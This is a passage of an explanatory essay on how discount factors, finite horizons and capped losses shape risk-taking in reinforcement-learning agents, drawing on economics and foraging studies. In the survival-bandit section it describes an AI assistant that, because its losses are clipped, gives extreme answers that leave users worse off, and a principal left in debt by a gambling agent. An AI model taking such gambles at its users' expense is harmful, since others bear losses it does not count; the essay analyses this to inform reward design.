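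With γₑ = 0.99, γ = 0.97 and R = 1.5, the bound is 100. The actual loss in the late-loss task is 100 − 75.4 = 24.6. Hu and colleagues note that the bound is usually very loose.

A Blackwell-optimal policy is patient but not necessarily cautious, and in the late-gain task it takes the gamble. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that, in the risk-neutral case, such a policy also earns the highest possible long-run average reward, but a principal may not care about the long run. Over 50 steps of the late-loss task, the risky option averages 59, while the safe, Blackwell-optimal option yields 50. A risk-neutral principal who counts only those 50 steps would do better with an agent trained at a lower γ.

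Blackwell's proof doesn't carry over directly to agents with a stated aversion to risk. *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024) explains that the optimal values for these agents are no longer ratios of polynomials in γ, and that the optimal policy may have to change over time.

### Discounting as a chance of ending

*Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) describes how to replace a discount factor γ with an equivalent constant chance of ending, by adding a state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave. Every other state leads to it with probability 1−γ. The agent then receives the full reward at step t with probability γᵗ, instead of receiving it for certain with weight γᵗ. Each policy has the same expected value either way, so a risk-neutral agent makes the same choices.

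The distributions still differ. In Feinberg and Fei's example of a constant reward at γ = 0.99, only random stopping produced any spread, and that spread is lopsided. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from the start, its total under random stopping averages 100, but half of the runs end with 69 or less, while 37% end with more than 100.

A risk-averse agent can value discounting and random termination differently, even when the expected return is the same. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, describe an agent that has no choices and loses 0.2 at every step. With γ = 0.9 the discounted return is exactly −2, and no degree of risk aversion changes its value. If the run instead continues with probability 0.9 at each step, the total still averages −2, but a few runs last long and lose much more. With risk aversion β = 0.5,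 the entropic certainty equivalent of the total is −6.1, and from β ≈ 0.53 it is minus infinity. Su and colleagues conclude that a discount factor is the wrong way to represent random termination in a risk-averse objective.

The termination reading also shows when an impatient choice is right. Suppose the run in the late-loss task has a 3% chance of ending after every step, whichever option the agent picks, and the risky option adds its own 1%. Without discounting, the safe option then averages 33.3 and the risky one 37.8, the same values as in the table for γ = 0.97. A risk-neutral principal should want the risky option. It also adds little spread, raising the standard deviation from 32.8 to 37.0. Without the 3% chance of ending, the risky option raises the standard deviation over 200 steps from 0 to 99.

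So it matters whether γ reflects a real chance that the run will end. Dewanto and Gallagher give engine failure and someone shutting down a robot as examples. They warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the chance of ending depends on the state or the agent's action. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* adds that a discounted task cannot represent a state in which the run is certain to continue.

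*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) studies an agent that tries to reach a target before it goes extinct. Discounting adds an imagined random deadline, independent of extinction, and the agent maximises its chance of reaching the target before both. A lower discount factor tends to bring the deadline forward, so the agent accepts more extinction risk to arrive in time. The same reasoning applies to the choice between the 60% plan and the 80% plan. At γ = 0.99, the 80% plan, which takes 50 steps, finishes before the deadline only 61% of the time, so its overall chance of success falls to 48%. The 60% plan takes only 10 steps, and its chance falls to 54%.

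### When the hazard is unknown

A constant γ corresponds to a hazard that the agent knows exactly. In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens if the hazard is uncertain, and Fedus and colleagues brought the result into reinforcement learning. Let λ be the hazard rate, the rate at which runs come to an end. If λ is known, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which equals γᵗ with γ = e^(−λ). If the agent instead believes that λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, it has to average the survival chance over all possible hazards:

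∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because a run that has lasted a long time probably has a low hazard. If k = 0.05, the agent starts with an expected hazard of 0.05 per step and should expect only 0.0045 after surviving 200 steps.

Psychologists have observed this pattern in people and animals. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million today, but would wait the extra day for $1.1 million if the two offers were 365 and 366 days away. A constant γ can't produce this reversal, because each day of waiting reduces the value by the same fraction.

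Uncertainty about the hazard gives late outcomes much more weight. At k = 0.05, a payoff 200 steps away keeps 9% of its weight, compared with less than 0.005% under a known hazard of 0.05. This can reverse the choice in the late-loss task. An agent that is sure of a hazard of 0.05 has γ ≈ 0.951 and takes the risky option. An agent with the uncertain hazard, choosing once for a run of up to 200 steps, values the safe option at about 48 and the risky one at 44. Both agents start with the same expected hazard, but the uncertain one gives more weight to the possibility that it has a long future to lose.

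Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting in Pathworld, a small environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. They trained the agent without any hazard, then evaluated it with a hidden hazard that was redrawn for each episode with k = 0.05. Under these conditions, the fourth and fifth paths are best, each with an expected reward of 2.22. An agent that used only the average hazard would pick the third path, whose expected reward is 2.07.

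The hyperbolic agent estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002. The best single γ, 0.975, gave an error of 0.566, although the agent using it still picked the right path. The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on assuming the right distribution of hazards. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, hardly better than the 0.266 with γ = 0.975.

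### Planning for the worst

Hu and colleagues prove that lowering γ is equivalent to planning for the worst model in a set of possible environment models, which seems to contradict the late-loss example. They use this result to explain why a lower γ can help an agent that learns from a fixed set of data.

For a given model M₀, the set contains every model in which the next state follows M₀ with probability 1−ε and otherwise comes from a distribution that can be anything but must be the same for all states and actions. According to the lemma, the policy with the highest worst-case return across these models under discount factor γ is also optimal in M₀ under the lower discount factor (1−ε)γ.

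In the worst model, the other distribution always sends the agent to the state with the lowest value. If W(s) is the value of state s when planning for this model, then

W(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + γ(1−ε) E W(s′) + γε · min W]

where r(s,a) is the reward for action a and E averages over the next states s′ in M₀. The last term is the same for every state and every action. Now let V(s) be the value of the state in M₀ under the lower discount factor:

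V(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + (1−ε)γ E V(s′)]

Adding the constant c = γε · min V/(1−γ) to every V(s) gives a solution of the first equation. This solution is unique, so W(s) = V(s) + c for every state s. Adding the same constant to every state's value does not change how actions compare, so the two agents make the same choices.

The lemma differs from the finding by Amit and colleagues that a lower γ acts as a penalty on large value estimates. Their result concerns an agent learning values from samples, while the lemma also holds for an agent that knows M₀ perfectly and calculates its best policy exactly.

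Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.97 corresponds to ε ≈ 2%. In the late-loss task, the worst state is the one in which the run has ended, so an agent with γ = 0.97 acts like an agent with γ = 0.99 that expects an extra 2% chance of ending at every step, whatever it does. This added pessimism makes the agent give up the safe option instead of making it more careful.

The imagined danger is the same for every action, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid the risky option. But it lowers the agent's expected future reward from 99 to 32.3. The risky option's own 1% chance of termination therefore lowers expected reward by 0.32 instead of 0.99. The option also adds 0.5 in immediate reward, which more than makes up for that loss, so the agent accepts the gamble.

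In the late-gain task, pessimism and caution do coincide. The imagined danger is again the same at every step, but the agent would receive the sure 10 before facing any of it and the gamble's payoff only after 20 steps of it.

To make the agent careful in the late-loss task, a designer would have to apply the pessimism to the risky option itself. Suppose the designer suspects that the risky option's chance of ending the run could be as high as 3% instead of 1%, and has the agent plan for 3%. At γ = 0.97, the risky option is then worth 25.4 and the safe one is still worth 33.3, so the agent chooses the safe option.

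## Rewards that arrive at an uncertain time

A time lottery pays a known prize at an uncertain date, whereas the late-gain task had a known date and an uncertain payoff. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the prize is 100. If the prize is sure to arrive at step 10, it is worth 100 · 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9. If it arrives at step 1 or step 19 with even odds, the average date is still step 10, but the expected value is (90 + 13.5)/2 = 51.8. The agent therefore prefers the uncertain date. A certain date would have to be about step 6 to be equally attractive.

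### Why discounting favours uncertain dates

The weight γᵗ falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Moving the prize from step 10 to step 1 adds 55.1 to its value, while moving it to step 19 takes away only 21.4. A curve of this shape is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. Jensen's inequality turns this into a general rule. If τ is the arrival date, then

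E[γ^τ] ≥ γ^(E[τ])

and the two sides are equal only if the date is certain.

The agent finds the uncertain date τ as good as a certain date of ln E[γ^τ] / ln γ. Apart from its sign, this is the entropic risk measure applied to −τ, with a risk-seeking β of ln γ (−0.105 at γ = 0.9 and −0.010 at γ = 0.99). The preference for uncertain dates weakens as γ approaches 1. Impatience alone could explain the agent's choices in the earlier tasks, but here the options have the same average date and differ only in spread. γ therefore acts as a risk attitude toward dates, not amounts.

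A principal who does not discount rewards gets 100 either way, provided that both dates fall within the judging horizon. If that horizon ends at step 12, the certain date still yields 100, but the uncertain date, which the agent prefers, yields either 100 or nothing.

For a fixed loss, the preference reverses. A loss of 100 at step 10 has a value of −34.9, against −51.8 for an even chance of the same loss at step 1 or step 19, so the agent prefers the loss whose timing is certain.

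The effect also occurs with other discount functions. In the *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"* (2020), DeJarnette, Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva prove that an agent always favours uncertain dates if and only if its discount function is convex. The hyperbolic discount function, 1/(1+kt), is convex. With no final date, a discount function that keeps falling cannot be concave throughout, because it would eventually drop below zero. An agent can still prefer a certain date just before an unusually steep drop in its discount function.

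### What people choose

In an experiment with real money, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) found that almost all participants made choices that violated the prediction (*Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*).

The *Questionnaire and Instructions of the Experiments* (2020) begins with five questions about payments of $10 to $20. One offered a choice between $15 in three weeks and $15 in either one or five weeks, with equal odds. In each of the five, both options had the same average date, but one option's possible dates were more spread out. Later questions raised the chance of the early date in steps of five percentage points to find where each person switched. Others measured ordinary risk aversion, using money paid the same day. At the end, die rolls selected one question for payment and settled any uncertain date, so participants knew their payment date before they left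 the lab.

"Almost all" is weaker evidence against expected discounted utility than it sounds, because the theory requires choosing the more spread-out option in all five opening questions. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would fail that requirement 97% of the time. The theory also predicts only a very weak preference when the delays are only a few weeks. Even for a very impatient participant, who values $10.50 in two weeks the same as $10 today, the uncertain date in the $15 question is worth less than two cents more than the certain one.

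The direction of the choices is better evidence. Pan (2022) reports in *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* that most of the 196 participants chose the safer date in most questions. Pan also describes two earlier surveys with conflicting results. Chesson and Viscusi found in 2003 that most of the business owners and managers they asked preferred the uncertain date, while Onay and Öncüler found in 2007 a preference for the certain date among 146 managers.

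### Stochastic impatience

A model that allows people to prefer a known date to an uncertain one has difficulty accommodating another preference, which DeJarnette and colleagues call stochastic impatience. Suppose one coin flip gives either 100 at step 1 or 50 at step 19, and another gives either 50 at step 1 or 100 at step 19. The prizes, dates and odds are the same, but the first gamble pairs the larger prize with the earlier date. Stochastic impatience is a general preference for that pairing.

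Every expected discounted utility maximiser has this preference. For prizes x > y and dates s < t, the gambles differ in value by ½(u(x) − u(y))(γˢ − γᵗ), which is always positive. At γ = 0.9, with utility equal to the prize, the gambles above are worth 48.4 and 29.3.

DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, within a very broad class of models, an agent that even once prefers a payment on a certain date to one on an uncertain date with the same average violates stochastic impatience. The class includes many models that depart from expected utility or use other forms of discounting. It excludes models with future bias, in which delaying two payments equally can make the earlier one more attractive relative to the later one.

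Pan proves a related result, and the same argument applies to the $15 question. Suppose a person is indifferent between $14 in one week and $15 in three weeks. Without future bias, $15 in five weeks must be at least as good as $14 in three weeks. So an even chance of $15 in one week or $15 in five weeks is at least as good as an even chance of $15 in one week or $14 in three weeks. Stochastic impatience implies that this second gamble is at least as good as an even chance of $14 in one week or $15 in three weeks. The person values both payments in that last gamble the same as $15 in three weeks. Receiving $15 in either one or five weeks, with even chances, is therefore at least as good as receiving $15 in three weeks for certain.

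### Ways out of the conflict

One option that DeJarnette and colleagues offer is to give up stochastic impatience and apply an increasing function φ to the discounted prize before averaging. The agent then maximises E[φ(γᵗu(x))]. With γ = 0.9 and u(x) = x, its choices are:

| φ(z) | 100 at step 10, or at step 1 or 19 | 100 early and 50 late, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| z | Uncertain date | 100 early |
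| ln z | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| −1/z | Certain date | 50 early |

The logarithm turns γᵗx into ln x + t ln γ, which is linear in the date, so the spread of dates no longer matters. Any function more concave than the logarithm makes the agent prefer a known date to an uncertain one, but also makes it prefer that the larger prize come later. The gamble that pays 100 early contains both the best result (100 at step 1) and the worst (50 at step 19), and a sufficiently risk-averse agent gives up its higher average to avoid that spread of results.

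This problem extends well beyond time lotteries. *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences* (Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva, 2025) compares two gambles. The first gives an even chance of permanently consuming 20% more from today or 10% more from next year. The second gives an even chance of permanently consuming 10% more from today or 20% more from next year. Stochastic impatience means preferring the first. Economists often use models that separate a dislike of risk from a dislike of uneven consumption over time, such as Epstein and Zin's. With the parameters used in several well-known papers, these models imply a preference for the second gamble.

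Dillenberger and colleagues show that any agent that applies φ to a whole discounted sum, as in the model Andersen and colleagues used for correlation aversion, violates stochastic impatience for gains if φ is too concave and for losses if φ is too convex. A designer who adds a concave φ to make an agent avoid bad runs may therefore also make it postpone its largest gains.

DeJarnette and colleagues' other option keeps stochastic impatience but evaluates risk separately at each date. The agent replaces each date's gamble with its certainty equivalent, then discounts those amounts. Suppose an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 30 to the agent. An even chance of receiving 100 at step 1 or step 19 is then worth 30 · (0.9 + 0.135) = 31.1, less than the 34.9 for a certain 100 at step 10.

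However, this rule does not account for the prize arriving exactly once. It assigns a value of 81 to a prize of 100 that arrives at step 2, but only 51.3 if the prize is equally likely to arrive at step 1 or step 2, even though it would never arrive later than step 2. Dillenberger and colleagues note that other economists have raised concerns about such violations of monotonicity, and about whether the agent would stick to its own plans.

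Pan keeps both expected utility and stochastic impatience by allowing future bias. The agent maximises E[φ(D(t)v(x))], where v(x) is the value of the prize. The function φ is no more concave than the logarithm, which preserves stochastic impatience. The discount function D must therefore fall fast enough at later dates to make φ(D(t)v(x)) concave in t. This is the reverse of the pattern in the $1 million example, where people became more patient when both payments were far away. Pan cites experiments that found each pattern, so the theorem shows that the preferences are compatible but not that people have them.

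*Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2020) replaces discounting with the growth rate of wealth. In the simplest version, a prize of 100 after 10 steps adds 10 per step. If the prize instead arrives after 1 or 19 steps with equal probability, the "ensemble" approach averages the two growth rates, which gives (100/1 + 100/19)/2 = 52.6 per step and strongly favours the uncertain date. The "time" approach measures how fast wealth grows if the person repeats the lottery many times. Each round then takes 10 steps on average, so wealth grows by 10 per step and the spread makes no difference.

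Berman and Kirstein find that the time approach fits the existing experiments better. The higher a lottery's ensemble growth rate was, the less attractive people found it compared with the certain date. But the time approach implies that people are indifferent to the spread of possible dates, so it can't explain why they would consistently prefer a date that is certain.

### Agents that earn more for finishing sooner

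Many training objectives turn an ordinary task into a time lottery. If success after τ steps earns γ^τ, an agent can increase its expected return by finishing sooner on average or by making its finishing time more variable.

Suppose a developer trains a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A correct answer earns γᴷ, where K is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of K among correct answers. The expected reward is J = p · E[γᴷ | correct]. With λ = −ln γ, expanding its logarithm gives

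ln J ≈ ln p − λμ + λ²σ²/2

The approximation is good if the spread of lengths is small compared with the effective horizon, and exact if the lengths are normally distributed. Greater accuracy, shorter answers and more variable lengths all raise the reward. One extra unit of variance raises it as much as cutting the average length by λ/2 tokens.

A choice between two methods shows how this could affect the model's behaviour. One method always takes 5,000 tokens. The other starts with a shortcut that takes 1,000 tokens and works half the time. If the shortcut fails, the model spends another 8,000 tokens solving the problem properly. Both methods always reach the right answer, and both average 5,000 tokens.

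| Reward for a correct answer | Steady method | Shortcut first |
|---|---|---|
| γᴷ with γ = 0.9999 | 0.607 | 0.656 |
| 1 − K/10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 up to 8,000 tokens, then 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 up to 4,000 tokens, then 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under γᴷ, the shortcut is as good as a steady method that takes 4,220 tokens. This discount can favour the shortcut even when it is somewhat less accurate, because a shortcut-first method that is right 80% of the time earns as much as a steady 5,000-token method that is right 86.5% of the time. A linear length penalty favours neither method, while a hard limit can favour either.

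The size of the effect depends on the spread in arrival times relative to the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9999, the effective horizon is 10,000 tokens and the shortcut earns 8% more. At γ = 0.99999, the shortcut earns 0.08% more, a difference that training noise could easily hide.

To test the prediction, an experimenter could train some copies of a model with γᴷ and others with a linear length penalty, also applied only to correct answers. The experimenter should tune the penalty so that both groups reach the same accuracy and average length. Otherwise, γᴷ could reduce the variance in length by shortening all answers, even if it also rewards spread. The experimenter would then sample many answers to each question and compare the variance of the correct ones question by question, because pooling the questions would mix this variance with differences in difficulty. The experimenter should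 record wrong answers separately, because γᴷ does not penalize their length.

A more direct test would let the model choose between two tools that always return the right answer. One would take a fixed number of tokens, and the other would take either 1,000 or 9,000 with equal probability. Varying the fixed number would show where the trained model switches from one tool to the other. At γ = 0.9999, the theory predicts a switch at 4,220 tokens, whereas a model that minimized the average number of tokens would switch at 5,000.

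### When uncertain timing is worth having

An agent that prefers uncertain dates is reading its objective correctly. Whether the preference serves the principal depends on why earlier completion is better.

If the run has a constant 10% chance of ending at each step, an agent that needs until step 10 to finish gets the prize 34.9% of the time. An agent with an even chance of finishing at step 1 or step 19 gets it 51.8% of the time. A principal who faces the same chance of the run ending should prefer the uncertain date, even if they dislike risk, because it gives them a higher chance of the same prize.

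The case is different if the designer chose γ to stabilise training or to keep answers short. If the principal pays a fixed price per token, only the average length affects the expected bill. Similarly, when an agent works through a long queue of similar tasks, its output per step depends only on the average time per task.

Predictable timing matters most when other work has to wait for the results. Suppose a project needs results from all ten agents, which work independently. If each agent takes exactly 10 steps, the project finishes at step 10. If each takes either 1 or 19 steps with even odds, the project finishes at step 19 in 99.9% of runs. But if the project needs only the first result, it almost always has one at step 1.

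A designer who wants predictable completion can set γ = 1 and penalize time directly. A constant penalty per step makes the agent indifferent to the spread of completion times, and a rising penalty makes it prefer a known completion time. If the total penalty for finishing at step τ is 0.1τ², a reward of 100 is worth 90 at step 10, but only 81.9 on average if it is equally likely to arrive at step 1 or step 19. The penalty for each additional step rises from 0.1 for the first to 3.7 for the nineteenth, so the agent grows more impatient as the task goes on and may abandon a slow task. This growing impatience is the future bias in Pan's theorem. The agent still follows its own plans as long as its state includes the number of steps already taken.

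## Fixed end dates, ruin and risk-taking near the end

An agent with a horizon truncated at step T ignores everything after that step, so it has less future reward to lose with each step, and its behaviour can change as the end date approaches.

In the late-loss task, an undiscounted agent with T = 200 plays safe for 159 steps and takes the risky option for the last 41. It averages 209.7, compared with 200 for playing safe throughout, but the risky option has ended 34% of its runs by step 200. Losing those runs matters only to a principal who wanted them to continue past step 200.

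### An agent with a budget

The incentive to gamble is stronger if the agent's losses are also capped. Researchers study this with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with random payoffs. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives the agent a budget that rises and falls with its payoffs. The agent plays until step T or until its budget reaches zero (ruin), whichever comes first.

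*Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) adds a parameter λ that sets how strongly the agent tries to avoid ruin. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) examine the attitude to risk that results when an agent simply maximises its expected total reward, without such a parameter.

In each round the agent takes an action and observes an outcome Y with reward R(Y). Its budget b then changes as follows:

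bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + max(−bₜ₋₁, R(Y))

An agent with a budget of 10 that suffers a loss of 100 therefore loses only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the reward that the agent actually experiences the clipped reward, R̃(Y, b). It equals max(−b, R(Y)) while the budget is positive, and zero after ruin. The value of having budget b in round t is

vₜ(b) = E[R̃(Y, b)] + Σ P(b′ | b) vₜ₊₁(b′)

where the sum covers only positive budgets b′, because a ruined agent earns nothing more. The clipped reward favours risk, since it hides the part of a loss that the agent cannot pay. This is the agent's limited liability. The sum favours caution, since every chance of ruin reduces the weight on future rewards.

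The clipped rewards add up to the change in the budget, so the agent maximises its expected final budget. In the last round, this budget is max(0, b + R(Y)), which stays flat as the reward increases up to the point of ruin and then rises in a straight line. This shape is convex, so the agent gains from spread in the reward, as it did with uncertain dates. In earlier rounds, the value of continuing drops abruptly to zero at ruin, which gives the agent a reason to avoid ruin.

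### One round left

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate the model with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If it falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme (very detailed) one. With one round left and a budget of 10, its options are:

| Action | Possible rewards | True mean | Clipped mean | Chance of survival |
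|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 90% |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 95% |

Clipping turns both −20 and −100 into −10. The moderate answer's mean rises from 7 to 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 10 = 8, and the extreme answer's rises from 4.5 to 0.95 · 10 − 0.05 · 10 = 9. The assistant therefore gives the extreme answer, although a user who bears the whole loss would be better off on average with the moderate one.

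In the last round, the assistant prefers the extreme answer at any budget below 50. At 50, the extreme answer's clipped mean has fallen to 7, the same as the moderate answer's. With a budget of 20 or less, the extreme answer is better than the moderate one in every round, because the assistant loses the same amount and the conversation ends after either answer's bad outcome, and the extreme answer's is half as likely.

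### More rounds to play

Asking for detail becomes more attractive at low budgets when many rounds are left, because it can't end the conversation. Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed the optimal policy by working backwards from the last round. At low budgets, the assistant gives the extreme answer when the horizon is short and asks for detail when it is long. It stops choosing the extreme answer at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. When the horizon is long and the budget is above 20, the assistant gives the moderate answer, which can no longer ruin it in a single round.

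A rough calculation shows why the change takes so many rounds. Starting with a budget of 1, the assistant can reach 21 by asking for detail 20 times or by giving two extreme answers. The extreme answers get there 18 rounds sooner, and each round from then on is worth about 7, but they carry a 9.75% chance of losing everything. If we ignore later setbacks, the two plans break even at about 184 rounds.

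Jarne Ornia and colleagues also give general conditions. Suppose that one action, â, always has the highest chance of surviving the next round, and that at low budgets its advantage over every other action is at least β̂. Let ε̂ be the most clipped reward the agent could give up in the current round by choosing â. The agent chooses â if

β̂ ≥ (ε̂ + v̄ − v̲) / v̄

where v̄ and v̲ are the highest and lowest values, over all positive budgets, of continuing from the next round. As the horizon grows, v̄ keeps growing. If an agent with a low budget can recover within a few rounds, the gap v̄ − v̲ does not grow nearly as fast. The right-hand side then shrinks towards zero, and even a small survival advantage is enough.

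A related theorem concerns survival to the end of the horizon. Let P(a) be the chance of surviving until T after action a, and ν(a) the mean return in the runs that survive. Ruin always costs the agent exactly its current budget b, so the agent prefers â to a if

b · (P(â) − P(a)) ≥ ν(a)P(a) − ν(â)P(â)

The left side is the expected saving from avoiding ruin, and the right side is the return given up in the runs that survive.

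For risk-seeking, let R̂(a) be the mean reward of action a when bad outcomes count as zero, and let ā be the action with the highest R̂. If the budget is so small that any loss means ruin, the agent chooses ā whenever

R̂(ā) − R̂(a) ≥ v̄ · P(a turns out well) − v̲ · P(ā turns out well) + b

for every alternative a. In the last round v̄ and v̲ are zero, so the advantage in good outcomes only has to exceed the budget.

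These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. In the assistant example, R̂ is 9.5 for the extreme answer and 9 for the moderate one, so the theorem guarantees risk-seeking in the last round only up to a budget of 0.5, but the assistant actually seeks risk up to a budget of 50. With β̂ = 0.05, the condition for short-term caution holds only from roughly 440 rounds, long after the assistant has stopped taking the risk. The theorems show which way behaviour changes, but finding where it changes requires computing the policy.

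A budget large enough to cover the worst possible loss in every remaining round prevents both clipping and ruin, so the agent chooses the action with the highest true mean. For the assistant, a budget of 100 per remaining round is always enough.

A principal may care about a longer period than the agent plans for. To estimate how much longer the agent's horizon must be before it prefers a safer action a′ to a risky action a\*, Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the approximation

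ΔT ∝ v₁(b) / β(a′, a\*)

where v₁(b) is the value of the task at the current horizon and β is the safer action's advantage in one-step survival when the budget is almost zero. The rule gives a proportion, not a number of rounds. It does match the rough calculation above. If an extreme answer had a 2.5% chance of ending the conversation instead of 5%, the break-even horizon would roughly double, from 184 rounds to 364. So the rarer the disaster, the longer the horizon needed to deter the agent from risking it.

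### Whether this is risk-seeking

Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that their terms differ from the standard ones. They call an agent risk-neutral if it picks the action with the highest immediate mean reward, risk-averse if it picks the one most likely to survive, and risk-seeking if it picks the one with the highest R̂. These labels can overlap. If the assistant had only the moderate and extreme answers and a budget of 10, the extreme one would be both risk-averse and risk-seeking. The standard definition compares gambles with equal means, but the assistant's three actions have different means.

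Their gambling example, which they also gave to several language models, is a cleaner test. The agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin is equally likely to win or lose $10, so it has a lower mean and a wider spread. An agent that was risk-neutral or risk-averse about the full payoffs would never choose the gold coin.

Over three rounds, starting with the gold coin gives an expected final budget of $6.875, and starting with the silver coin gives $6.50. The agent therefore starts with gold. If it wins, it has $11 and plays gold again. The results of the best plan are:

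| Result | Chance | Agent's final budget | Result for a principal who pays the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins, then silver | 25% | $22 | $22 |
| Win, loss, win | 12.5% | $11 | $11 |
| Ruin in round 1 or 3 | 62.5% | $0 | −$9 |

The principal ends up with $1.25 on average and is usually in debt, whereas playing silver three times would have guaranteed it $4. Over ten rounds, the agent starts with silver instead, because losing the first flip would now cost it nine more rounds of income. Only T has changed, but a different taste for risk would also explain why the agent accepts a different gamble. Fund managers judged over short periods can face a similar incentive to take risks.

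### Why larger penalties fail

In the assistant example, penalising the disaster more heavily has no effect at a budget of 10. Lowering the reward for the extreme answer's bad outcome from −100 to −10,000 still leaves a clipped reward of −10.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that if two actions have no outcomes in common, the principal can always make the agent avoid one by adding a large enough bonus to the outcomes of the other. Asking for detail is the only action that leads to a neutral user, so in the last round, at a budget of 10, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user makes the assistant ask for detail. The bonus can depend on the budget, so it need not affect the assistant's choices when the user is already satisfied.

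Such an alternative isn't always available. The moderate and extreme answers both usually satisfy the user, but the extreme answer does so more often, so a bonus for satisfaction would favour it. To make the moderate answer win at a budget of 10, the principal would have to give a positive reward for leaving the user dissatisfied.

Penalties fail here because the model limits what the agent can lose. If the training reward included the full −100 in the round that ended the conversation, the extreme answer's mean would again be 4.5, and the assistant would give the moderate answer in the last round. So before relying on a penalty, a designer should check that the agent receives it in full. The reward would still omit any harm that occurs only after the episode ends.

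The model also assumes a single budget, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly. An agent that has to learn the odds could miss the advantage of gambling or misjudge when to stop.

### Hungry animals near dusk

Biologists had found a similar pattern decades earlier. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes an experiment in which Thomas Caraco and colleagues gave yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, a choice between a feeder with a fixed number of seeds and one whose number varied around the same mean. Birds with plenty of energy preferred the fixed feeder, while birds running short preferred the variable one.

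David Stephens formalised this result in 1981 as the energy-budget rule, which Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, explain in detail. A small bird in winter has to reach a level of reserves xₛ by dusk to survive the night. It starts with x₀, has time s left to feed, and gains g per unit of time on average at either feeder. The rule says that it should choose the variable feeder if

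x₀ + gs < xₛ

and the steady one if the inequality is reversed. If the bird expects to fall short, only an unusually good day can save it. If it expects to have enough, only a bad day can kill it.

Suppose a bird still needs 10 units of energy to survive and gains 1 per hour on average. For simplicity, let its total gain be normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 at the steady feeder and 4 at the variable one. With 12 hours left, the bird has a 98% chance of surviving at the steady feeder and 69% at the variable one. With 8 hours left, the chances are 2% and 31%. With the same reserves, the bird should therefore choose the steady feeder early in the day and the variable one later, just as the assistant with a low budget should play safe when many rounds remain and gamble when few do.

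The bird's reasons differ from the assistant's, though. In Stephens's model, reserves above the threshold have no extra value, whereas the assistant keeps every unit of reward. The model also compares the bird's reserves with the threshold only at dusk, while the assistant can be ruined in any round.

Alasdair Houston and John McNamara extended the rule in 1982 to birds that can switch feeders during the day. At each choice, the bird should compare the reserves it now expects to have at dusk with the threshold. While time remains, the value of its reserves rises in an S-shaped curve instead of jumping at the threshold. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, Lim and colleagues add that the preference fades at very low and very high energy budgets. For example, a bird that needs 100 more units by dusk will almost certainly die whichever feeder it picks.

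Causes of death other than starvation can change the prediction. In a 1991 model by McNamara, Merad and Houston, a constant risk of death from predators or disease has no effect on the best choice if the animal only needs to avoid starvation. If the animal can also reproduce once its reserves reach an upper level, the same risk can make gambling worthwhile even when the animal gains energy on average, because it may not live long enough to reach that level slowly. A low discount factor had the same effect on the agent trying to reach a target before extinction.

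Experiments have given the rule much weaker support than the junco result suggested. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review by Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. Recent tests point in different directions:

| Study | Animals with plenty of food | Animals short of food |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical lizards | Preferred the steady option | Chose the variable option more often |
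| Rats | Preferred the steady option | Indifferent |
| Mice | Indifferent | Preferred the steady option |

The lizard result, from *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, fits the rule, although the experimenters varied how long the animals went without food and did not measure their energy budgets. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, where the travel time between food patches determined how rich the environment was, the rats' preferences shifted in the predicted direction, but the rats never preferred risk. *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* found the opposite of the prediction, at least if food deprivation counts as a negative energy budget.

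Houston and Rosenström also caution that experimenters' predictions may not match the conditions in which an animal evolved, and they see a problem in the order of choices. The rule never predicts that an animal will leave the variable option just after a loss, because the loss makes a large win more necessary, but monkeys and people often do leave it. The rule correctly describes what would maximise survival in its model, but most of the animals tested did not behave as researchers expected from it.

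### Clocks in training

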